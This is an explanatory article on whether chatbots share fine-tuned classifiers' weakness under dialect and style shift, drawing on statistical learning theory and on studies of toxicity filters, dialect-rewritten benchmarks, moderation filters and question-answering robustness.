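# Do chatbots keep the weakness of fine-tuned classifiers when dialect or writing style changes?

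## The identical-distribution assumption and where a chatbot could break it

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as toxic or harmless, praise or complaint. Engineers now usually build one by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of a single task. The resulting *fine-tuned classifier* tends to work well on text that resembles its examples. It has often worked badly on dialects and unfamiliar styles, and the usual explanation is that such text was missing or scarce in the examples. Chatbots are built with the same technology, but with far more text and several further stages of training. Whether they share the classifiers' weakness, and for the same reason, depends on what exactly the weakness was.

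Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of English. *Standard English* here means the variety used in most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. *African American English* is a variety with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak and write.

### Error under two distributions

Statistical learning theory treats every text that a model meets as a random draw. Let P be the distribution behind the training examples and Q the distribution of what arrives after deployment. Each draw is a pair (X, Y), a text and its correct label. A loss function ℓ charges the model f for its mistakes, in the simplest case one point for a wrong label and nothing for a right one. The expected error is the average charge:

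R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)] under the training distribution

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] under the deployment distribution

Nobody can observe either number directly. Engineers keep some labelled examples out of training, called the held-out set, and measure the error rate on them. If those examples come from P, this rate approaches R_P(f) as the set grows. To use it to predict the error rate for users, engineers must also assume that the texts a model receives in use, and their labels, come from the same distribution as its training examples. This is the *identical-distribution assumption*. Any difference between P and Q is a *distribution shift*. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as P and Q being the same in both texts and labels.

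Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the deployment error as R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f), where Δ(f) is the change in error when the distribution shifts from P in training to Q in deployment. The held-out set measures the first term and contains no information about the second. The proof uses a set A of inputs that never occur under P but do occur under Q, and compares two worlds that have the same labels outside A and opposite labels on A. The training and held-out data are identical in both worlds, so any training method produces the same model in both, and wherever that model is right on A in one world, it is wrong in the other.

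The proof allows arbitrary labels on A, which real dialects don't have, but experiments still support its warning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained a hundred classifiers from BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers differed only in the random starting weights of the classifying layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentences that defeat the shortcut of answering "follows" whenever two sentences share their words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the same classifiers' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied much less on most other kinds of test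 sentence.

Newer classifiers still have this problem. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that the scores of machine-written text detectors on familiar data poorly predicted their performance on new topics and new generators. Pooling several training sets helped but did not fully solve the problem.

Any guarantee about Q therefore needs an assumption that relates Q to P. Zhao gives a bound for two-label tasks, due to Ben-David and colleagues: R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ*. Here d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways that matter to the class of models in use, and λ* is the combined error of the single model that does best on both. For dialect, λ* ought to be small, since plenty of people read two varieties without trouble, so the term to worry about is d.

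### When the texts change and when the answers change

The distribution of text-label pairs combines the distribution of texts, P(X), with the rule that gives the correct label for a text, P(Y | X). *Covariate shift* is a change in the texts but not the rule, while *concept shift* is a change in the rule. Researchers who study dialect usually aim for covariate shift and create it with *parallel pairs*, which present the same question in two varieties of a language and have the same correct answer.

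The distinction is less clear in practice. Suppose a comprehension test contains the sentence "He be working late" and asks whether the man is at work tonight. In African American English the "be" marks a habit, so the sentence leaves the question open. A reader who takes "be" for a slip of "is" will answer yes. The correct answer depends on who wrote the sentence. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) formalize this kind of case in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* by letting the correct label depend on both the text and variables outside it, such as attributes of the people who wrote or labelled it. The rule that links the text and these variables to the label may be stable, but when a model has only the text, the correct answers appear to change. Standard corrections for covariate shift adjust for what the model can observe, so they leave part of the error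 in place.

A shift in the texts alone can be harmless. A straight line fitted to measurements taken between 0 and 20 degrees still works at 30 degrees if the true relation is a straight line. If the relation is a curve, the line that best fits the cooler range will be wrong in the warmer one. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. When the rule for the labels is unchanged and the family of models contains that rule, no method can beat ordinary training on P by more than a constant factor. The excess error under Q is then at most of the order of Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of training examples, and I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information a typical text from each distribution gives about the model's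 parameters.

In the formula, the trace is large if reading a dialect depends on parameters that the training text rarely exercises. The model then needs many more examples, but with enough of them the error still goes to zero. If the training text never exercises those parameters, I_P has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds, much as in Zhao's set A.

This reassurance may not extend far to neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue, plausibly, that very large models are flexible enough to represent nearly any true rule. But their main theorem also assumes that a single setting of the parameters fits the training data best, and they can relax this assumption only somewhat. The hundred BERT classifiers appear to be a hundred different settings that fit the training data about equally well, and McCoy and colleagues explain them in much the same way.

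### A test set that is two per cent dialect

Suppose a company tests a classifier on comments of which 98% are in standard English and 2% in a dialect. The classifier labels 95% of the standard comments correctly and 60% of the dialect comments. Its overall score is

0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.3%.

The company then deploys it on a site where half the users write in the dialect. The score there is

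0.50 × 95 + 0.50 × 60 = 77.5%.

The error rate has almost quadrupled, from 5.7% to 22.5%, although the model has not changed. The whole increase comes from the larger share of comments written in dialect. The *dialect gap*, accuracy on standard text minus accuracy on dialect text, is 35 percentage points on the site, the same as in the company's own test. Nobody noticed the gap in the test because dialect comments contributed so little to the average. A classifier that got every one of them wrong would still have scored 93.1%.

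If the training data had the same make-up as the test data, 2% of it was in the dialect, so it is wrong to say, as people often do in such cases, that the model had never seen the dialect. Had the dialect been absent from both sets, the company would have seen a score of 95% and could not have calculated the 60% from its own data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes the two situations by treating the data as a weighted mixture of groups. In *domain generalization*, the groups met in use are absent from training, while in *subpopulation shift*, every group appears in training and only the proportions change.

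When the proportions of groups change, a developer can score each group separately, collect more examples of the weak one, or train the model to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average. As Zhao points out, the last method does not help with a group that is missing from the training data. *WILDS* acknowledges an intermediate case, where a group is present but very rare. If a group makes up 2% of a test of 1,000 comments, its accuracy is measured on 20 comments, and a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The company in the example might therefore have checked the group's accuracy and reasonably distrusted the result.

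### How engineers make a classifier and a chatbot

McCoy and colleagues trained their classifiers in the usual way. They added a small layer to pretrained BERT, with three outputs for whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then trained both the new layer and BERT itself in three passes through one labelled collection of sentence pairs. The P that matters most for such a model is that collection, which anyone can inspect.

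A chatbot has no single collection of this kind. The first stage of its training, *pretraining*, uses a huge body of unlabelled text. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes this as maximising the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the text. The *perplexity* of a text is e raised to the average of −log P per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the dialect half of a parallel pair has a higher perplexity than the standard half, the pretraining data probably contained less text like it. This is a rough guide, because misspellings and rare names also raise perplexity.

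The next stage is *instruction tuning*, further training on prompts paired with good responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly shapes how a model responds and adds little new ability. If that is right, a chatbot that cannot parse a dialect probably never learned to in pretraining, while one that parses it but still answers badly may have picked up the fault later.

The next stage is *preference tuning*, in which people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers often first fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score r. In the standard version, which Zhao sets out, the probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Only differences between scores matter, and a score for a response unlike any in the comparisons is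 an extrapolation. The reward model is itself fine-tuned on labelled examples, so a chatbot's training may involve a model much like the old classifiers. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning on reasoning*, the model attempts problems and is rewarded when its answer passes an automatic check, for example when a program it wrote runs correctly.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the proportions for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 100 billion concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, trained the model to handle long documents. Instruction tuning, preference tuning by a method that needs no separate reward model, and reinforcement learning followed. Each stage has its own distribution, so a message in African American English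 could be fairly familiar from pretraining, rare among the tuning prompts and absent from the reasoning problems.

### Outside which distribution?

This makes "out of distribution" hard to apply to chatbots. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that test data may resemble the pretraining data or even be part of them, so a drop in accuracy may reflect distance from the pretraining and tuning data combined, rather than from the tuning data alone. Pretraining corpora are also so large that even a rare variety can be well represented. A variety that made up one ten-thousandth of a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would still supply 590 million tokens. Widely written dialects are therefore more likely to be rare in a pretraining corpus than absent from it.

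Outsiders usually cannot check how rare a language variety is in a model's training data. Anthropic (2026) says in its summary of training content for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". For Claude Fable 5, it describes a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data. Neither description is enough to estimate the share of African American English. *Olmo 3* is an exception, because Ettinger and colleagues released the data from every training stage. Even there the stages overlap, because the team deliberately put some instruction data into the later part of base training. The web text used for pretraining also changes steadily in length, grammar and topics, according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), which finds that models lose more performance when they go from past text to future text than in the other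 direction.

Researchers get around the problem by choosing a distribution they can control. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, keep the pretrained model fixed and define shift relative to the prompts used in instruction tuning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a more drastic method, which is to train a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then add errors to a chosen share of the words. This method produces a very clean shift, but only in a toy model.

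### Dialect, style and typing noise

Typing errors are a convenient shift to manufacture, but they are a poor stand-in for dialect. Take the sentence "He usually works late" and write it three other ways:

- in African American English: "He be working late."
- in the style of a text message: "he works late like every night lol"
- with typing noise: "He usualy wroks late."

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a dialect by the social background of its speakers and a register by the situation in which people use it. Style here means something close to register. The person who wrote the text message would write differently in a job application, and so would a speaker of any dialect. Noise follows no grammar and is unintended, so it is neither a dialect nor a register.

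A spelling corrector can undo typing noise without losing anything, but if it "corrects" the dialect sentence to "He is working late", it changes a habit into an event. A model may therefore tolerate typing errors well and still misread a dialect. Real messages often mix all three, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a wrong answer.

### Four explanations for a gap

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80% of a set of questions in standard English and 70% of their parallel versions in African American English, a dialect gap of 10 points. (Some researchers prefer to measure *effective robustness*, which is accuracy on the shifted data beyond what accuracy on the original data predicts.) At least four things could have produced the 10-point gap.

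*Tuning mismatch* means that a chatbot's fine-tuning data differ from what its users write, which is the same weakness fine-tuned classifiers have. If this causes the gap, the gap should shrink as the tuning data become more like the users' text, with the pretrained model held fixed.

The weakness may instead come from pretraining. Grieve and colleagues argue that a language model always models the language varieties in its corpus, whether or not anyone has identified them, and that it should work poorly for groups whose language the corpus under-represents. On this account, *thin pretraining coverage*, the gap should exist before any tuning and be widest for the varieties rarest in the pretraining data.

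*Different treatment of the writer* would mean that the model understands the text, infers from it who is writing, and responds differently as a result. Such a chatbot could restate a dialect message accurately and still give its author a different answer than it would give to the same message in the standard dialect. Training on more dialect text might not fix this, and might possibly make the model better at inferring who is writing.

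Finally, the gap may come from the experiment itself. The person or program that rewrote the questions may have changed their meaning or made it less clear. If an *altered task* accounts for the gap, the gap should shrink once fluent speakers of the dialect have removed the pairs whose two versions no longer mean the same thing.

These explanations can all apply to the same chatbot, to different degrees. Only tuning mismatch would mean that chatbots have kept the classifiers' weakness in the strict sense. Thin pretraining coverage also causes failure under distribution shift, but the shift is from the pretraining data rather than the tuning data, so adding a few thousand dialect prompts to the tuning data would probably help little.

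## Toxicity filters and grammar tests: how fine-tuned classifiers fail on dialect

Much of classifiers' reputation for failing on dialect comes from toxicity filters, which decide whether a post is offensive, abusive or hateful. Social media companies use these filters to decide which posts to hide or remove. In 2019 two groups of researchers showed that filters trained on the usual research data flagged African American English far more often than other English. The details mostly suggest causes other than distribution shift. Tests that rewrite standard English by grammatical rule are better evidence of failure under distribution shift.

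### Toxicity filters and African American English

Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In African American English, "his ass" can just mean "him". The example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which looked for the source of such scores in two collections of tweets labelled by paid annotators. The smaller collection has about 25,000 tweets, marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. Its makers found the tweets by searching Twitter for words from HateBase, an online list of hate-speech terms. The larger has about 100,000 tweets, marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets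 and census data for the places those tweets came from.

A tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.36).

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the first classifier labeled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. The second classifier's false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. On tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was Black.

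Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simpler kind of classifier, based on counts of words and short phrases, on each of five Twitter datasets. They then applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose language resembled that of either Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on the HateBase tweets labeled 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's as offensive. A gap also appeared with a dataset labeled by feminist and anti-racist activists, where the classifier marked 2.3% of the first group's tweets and 1.2% of the second's as sexist.

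Davidson and colleagues compared the two groups on unlabelled tweets, so these rates show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong. The groups might also use certain words at different rates, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. Most of the disparities shrank but remained, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, one classifier marked 7.4% of the first group's tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the second's. Among tweets containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur, the same classifier marked 91.2% and 93.0%, respectively.

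### Errors without a shift

The 46.3% figure comes from held-out tweets in the same collection as the training tweets, so the classifier failed even though its training and test data had the same distribution. Its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, a dialect gap of minus 6.8 points. A company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the filter worked better for speakers of the dialect.

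Annotators must have marked at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test set as offensive. The classifier made errors on only 5.7% of all the tweets in this dialect, and those errors include every harmless tweet it called offensive. If it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, such tweets can have made up at most 0.057 / 0.463, or about 12%, of the African American English tweets.

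A classifier trained on data where tweets in one dialect are labeled offensive more often will treat the dialect itself as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a tweet is labeled "offensive" are the odds for its dialect multiplied by how much more often its wording occurs in offensive tweets than in others. Suppose the wording is three times as common in harmless tweets. If seven in eight tweets in the dialect are labeled offensive, the odds are 7 × 1/3 = 7/3, a probability of 70%. In a dialect where half the tweets are labeled offensive, the odds are 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. The classifier would flag the first tweet and pass the second, and both decisions would be the best available on the training distribution.

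Part of the skew came from how researchers collected the tweets. Davidson and colleagues point out that some HateBase keywords are common in African American English, so the search brought in too many tweets in that dialect. The training data therefore lacked harmless tweets in the dialect, rather than tweets in the dialect overall, which is the usual complaint. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a classifier could learn a false link between dialect and abuse from such data even if every label were correct.

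Annotators also contributed to these failures. Sap and colleagues asked workers to rate whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 without the extra information and 0.44 with either kind. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the higher ratings must have come partly from annotators not knowing the author's dialect or race.

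This doesn't show that 0.44 is correct. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also strengthen annotators' biases. Those biases can end up in a finished product. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts agreed more closely with the ratings of annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

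Distribution shift probably made such a filter less accurate once it was deployed, because harmless tweets in the dialect are much more common on Twitter than in a collection built from a list of slurs. Biased labels are a separate problem. If annotators label more dialect tweets the same way, the classifier will learn the mistake more thoroughly, and a held-out test labeled by the same annotators will count the mistake as correct. Chatbots could inherit this problem without any distribution shift, because reward models also learn from people's judgments.

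### Benchmarks rewritten by grammatical rule

To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers need pairs of texts that differ only in dialect and whose correct answers don't depend on anyone's opinion of the dialect. Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) made such pairs for *VALUE* by rewriting sentences from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, in African American English. They wrote rules for eleven grammatical features. One rule drops forms of "to be", so that "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before", and another turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". They also changed vocabulary and spelling, using a dictionary of 1,988 word pairs that they extracted from tweets and filtered by hand.

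In Atlanta, speakers of the dialect checked 2,556 of the rewritten sentences, with three people reviewing each one. For every rule they reviewed, a majority accepted more than 91% of the changes. Unanimous approval was less common, with a low of 58% for the rule that turns "there is" into "it's" or "dey". The speakers also corrected or confirmed a smaller set of test sentences.

The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining data, on the original GLUE tasks. When they rewrote the test sentences, the model's accuracy at sorting film reviews into positive and negative fell from 94.6% to 92.4%. Changing only the grammar lowered accuracy to 93.2%, so unfamiliar vocabulary was only part of the difficulty. Accuracy was 92.0% on the set that speakers had checked, so bad rewriting doesn't explain the drop.

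When the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, double negatives turned 6.9% of its correct answers into wrong ones, and missing verb endings did this to 2.9%. After a double negative, the model often answered "contradiction" when the sentences were merely unrelated. It may have learned to treat negative words as a sign of contradiction, a shortcut much like the one McCoy and colleagues found with shared words.

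The follow-up, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), covers 189 features and 50 varieties of English. Its main test is CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. The researchers rewrote the questions in dialect but left the passages in standard English. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. The table shows RoBERTa's scores on both benchmarks, with and without rewritten text in the training data. *VALUE* added the rewritten text to the original data, while *Multi-VALUE* replaced the original questions with rewritten ones.

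| Benchmark and task | Variety | Standard test | Dialect test | Dialect test after training on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VALUE*, film reviews | African American English | 94.6 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| *VALUE*, matching questions to answers | African American English | 92.8 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| *Multi-VALUE*, questions about a passage | Chicano English | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| *Multi-VALUE*, questions about a passage | African American English | 81.8 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
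| *Multi-VALUE*, questions about a passage | Indian English | 81.8 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| *Multi-VALUE*, questions about a passage | Singapore English | 81.8 | 68.8 | 80.2 |

This is roughly what one would expect if the gap came from a difference between training and test text. Chicano English, whose grammar is close to the standard, lowered the model's score by almost nothing, while Singapore English, which is much further away, lowered it by 13 points. Training on the dialect used in the test recovered most of the loss, but training on a different dialect could be nearly useless, so the benefit didn't come from variety itself. A model trained on questions in African American English scored 69.2 on Singapore English, barely better than the model trained on standard English.

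Another possible explanation for the CoQA result is that the rewritten questions no longer match the wording of the passages. The researchers checked this with a task that has no passage, in which a model turns a question into a database query. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. Its queries returned the right result for 75.6% of the standard questions and 66.9% of those in African American English, so the mismatch with the passages can't fully explain the CoQA result.

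The gaps in the table are probably somewhat too large, though. Native speakers accepted only 66.1% of the rewritten Indian English questions as they stood. After the speakers fixed or removed the faulty changes, the score of the model trained on standard English rose from 76.1 to 77.7, and the dialect gap shrank from 5.7 points to 4.1. This suggests that more than a quarter of the original gap came from rewrites that altered the task or used dialect features more densely than is natural. The check was much weaker for African American English, because *Multi-VALUE* had only one validator who spoke the urban variety.

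The recovery after training may also look better than it is, because the same rules produced both the training and the test questions. But the model's score also rose, from 77.7 to 80.5, on the Indian English questions that speakers had checked, so it had learned more than the quirks of the rules.

The experiments show that changing the tuning data can close most of the gap, but they don't rule out thin pretraining coverage as one of its causes. RoBERTa may have performed poorly on Singapore English because its pretraining data contained little of it, and CoQA's large training set may have been enough to make up for that.

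### Pretrained classifiers on other kinds of shift

Strictly speaking, neither of the two toxicity studies tested a fine-tuned classifier. Both used classifiers that were already dated in 2019. Sap and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, with pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model. Davidson and colleagues used classifiers with no pretraining. However, Sap and colleagues report that the choice of classifier made no difference to their findings in preliminary experiments.

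For other shifts, the choice of model mattered a great deal. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, using seven datasets. In a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings, an LSTM lost more than 35% of its performance, while RoBERTa improved slightly. A BERT classifier trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on new telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech.

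RoBERTa was more robust than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this may be because its pretraining data was larger and more diverse. Larger versions of the same model were not reliably better. The amount of pretraining text cannot fully explain robustness, since BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens, while the weaker models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion. But Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when the data were noisy.

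By 2023, some of the standard tests were no longer difficult. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs of training and test sets that researchers commonly used to study shift, and fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than three points on the shifted one. Other pairs remained hard. For example, models that detect paraphrases scored about 93% on ordinary question pairs, but the best scored only 50.9% on a set designed to mislead them.

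By that three-point standard, RoBERTa's results in *VALUE* would also count as robust on film reviews and question matching, where the dialect gaps were 2.2 and 1.4 points. The losses were larger on CoQA and the database task, where a model has to work out exactly what a question means. How badly a fine-tuned classifier fails on dialect depends heavily on the task.

Gupta and colleagues also examined tests that edit a text until a model changes its answer. Such a test is fair only if the edit doesn't change the correct answer. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they estimated that three of five popular editing methods changed the correct answer about 40% of the time, and a fourth did so even more often. GPT-4 was wrong in perhaps 10 to 20% of cases, so these estimates are rough, but many apparent failures were clearly not errors by the tested model. Any dialect test can have the same problem if no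 speaker of the dialect has checked its sentences.

### Moderation filters in 2026

Many companies now run a separate moderation classifier alongside a chatbot or image generator to screen what users write. There is little recent evidence on whether these filters penalise dialect, and the most direct comes from image generation. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image requests in five varieties of English and counted how many each filter flagged.

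NSFW-T, an open filter built on a compressed version of BERT, flagged 15.6% of the requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate in Indian English was almost the same as in standard English, and its rate in Jamaican English was lower, at 8.0%. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 0.2% or less in every variety. A current filter can therefore avoid a high rate of false alarms on dialect, but outsiders cannot tell what made the difference because OpenAI keeps its training data secret.

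Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors to the standard requests until, by a numerical measure of similarity, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The errors never changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by more than about 0.4 points, so evidently the kind of change mattered, not its size. The false-alarm rate of a second filter, LatentGuard, rose by 4.3 points in African American English, but typing errors alone raised it by 3.1, so most of that increase could be a reaction to any unfamiliar text.

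The rewritten requests change more than dialect. One describes a boy on a skateboard "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", which is slang and casual style as much as African American English. It scored 0.92 for toxicity, compared with 0.05 for the original. No native speaker checked the rewritten requests, and the researchers say the requests don't represent any community's speech.

They also ran a more informative training experiment, in which they fine-tuned the same type of model as NSFW-T on standard English only, ten times with different random seeds. The false alarm rates on dialect and standard English differed by 11.5 points on average. When dialect made up 1% of a training set of the same size (about 40 requests, by their numbers), the difference was 0.1 points. With equal shares of all six varieties, there was no difference. Unlike in the Twitter data, the labels were the same for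 every variety, so tuning mismatch is the natural explanation.

The damage varied widely between seeds, as it did among the hundred BERT classifiers of McCoy and colleagues. Training on Standard English alone apparently didn't determine how the model would treat dialect, but adding a few dialect examples did. The task may have been unusually easy, though, because the harmful and harmless requests came from two different sources, and several of the trained models told them apart almost perfectly. A few dozen examples might help much less where harmful and harmless requests are harder to distinguish.

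Toxicity filters can mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that moderation systems still rely too much on the form of a message and too little on what it does. They cite a 2021 test in which two fine-tuned classifiers and two commercial services correctly passed only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless sentences containing ordinary swearing. They attribute the gap to training data that include plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly uses of slurs. They also tested five open systems, including two current moderation models, in eleven languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. These tests compare languages, not dialects, so they don't show how often the newest filters misjudge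 African American English.

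## Question answering: 350 models compared, fine-tuned and prompted

RoBERTa's dialect gaps mostly shrank when researchers added dialect to its tuning data. If narrow tuning data cause the weakness, a language model not tuned for the task should have less of it. Engineers can use a pretrained model without tuning by *prompting* it, which means writing out the task as text for the model to continue. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the new question, while *in-context learning* adds a few solved examples. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

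Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared prompting with fine-tuning across more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They gave fine-tuned and prompted models the same tests and could separate robustness from general ability. This makes the experiment worth examining closely, even though the models are now obsolete and none was a chatbot in the modern sense.

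### SQuAD and fifteen other datasets

The original distribution was SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. In one example, the task is to read a passage about student media at the University of Notre Dame and answer how many student newspapers there are ("three"). Scores are again F1, and people reach around 95.

The shift came from the other fifteen datasets, whose passages include Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, news stories, medical articles, film plots and school science textbooks. One dataset pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with text from Google searches, and another comes from English exams in China.

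The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. For standard fine-tuning, the researchers added a new layer that picks out the answer in the passage, then trained the whole model on SQuAD. For prompt fine-tuning, they kept the model's own output layer and trained the model to write the answer. For in-context learning, they put one or four solved SQuAD examples in the prompt. They did not train any model on the other fifteen datasets.

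### Effective robustness

A drop in score from SQuAD to the other datasets is hard to interpret by itself. Some of the datasets may be harder, and a stronger model will usually do better on all of them. Awadalla and colleagues therefore plotted each model's average score on the other datasets against its SQuAD score, and fitted a trend line to the fully fine-tuned models. A model's *effective robustness* is how far its average score on the other datasets lies above that line.

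The formula, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) give it in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, is

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Here acc_in and acc_out are the model's accuracies on the original and shifted data, and β is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. The trend is straighter if accuracies are converted to logits, where logit(a) = log(a / (1 − a)). Logits spread out high accuracies, where a gain of the same number of percentage points removes a larger share of a model's errors. For example, a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half. For one pair of image tests, Andreassen and colleagues found that the conversion raised the share of variation that a straight line explains from 98.1% to 99.8%.

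Suppose the trend is logit(β) = 0.8 × logit(acc_in) − 0.8, and consider two invented models.

- Model A is fine-tuned and scores 90% on SQuAD and 72% elsewhere. Its SQuAD logit is log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The trend predicts a logit of 0.96, or 72.3%, so its effective robustness is −0.3 points.
- Model B is prompted and scores 80% on SQuAD and 68% elsewhere. Its SQuAD logit is 1.39. The trend predicts 0.31, or 57.7%, so its effective robustness is 10.3 points.

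Model B has much higher effective robustness, but Model A is more accurate both on SQuAD and elsewhere, so it is the better choice for accuracy. Effective robustness is useful for diagnosis because it shows that Model A's skill is more specific to SQuAD.

### What happened to the 350 models

Nearly every model scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD, and the drop was largest for the models that did best on SQuAD. Zero-shot and in-context models scored well above the trend on the other datasets, given their SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two were about equal on the other datasets.

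These comparisons mix models that differ in size and pretraining data. Awadalla and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by prompt fine-tuning GPT-type models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, a model's SQuAD score rose and its effective robustness fell. The tuning must have caused the change, since the pretrained model was the same each time.

Little else affected robustness. Fully fine-tuned models of different architectures followed the same trend, and among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, size was not strongly related to robustness. Neither two training methods designed to improve robustness nor methods that freeze most of the pretrained parameters noticeably improved it. Six RoBERTa models that differed only in random starting weights and data order were about equally robust, whereas the hundred BERT classifiers of McCoy and colleagues had varied enormously.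 Averaging over fifteen datasets probably hides the kind of narrow failure McCoy and colleagues were looking for.

The pattern did not hold on every dataset. On new Wikipedia passages, all models did nearly as well as on SQuAD. On the *Jeopardy!* questions, most prompted models showed no extra robustness; GPT-J and OPT 175B were the strongest exceptions. For the in-context tests, the researchers cut each passage to 200 tokens, which may have removed some answers and made those models look worse than they were.

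### How fine-tuning could narrow a model

Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of image classifiers repeatedly during fine-tuning. In pretrained models, it rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on the tests that most closely resembled the tuning data, but some remained on two more distant tests. Models that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. At its most robust point, one pretrained model correctly classified a tenth of the images that every standard model got wrong.

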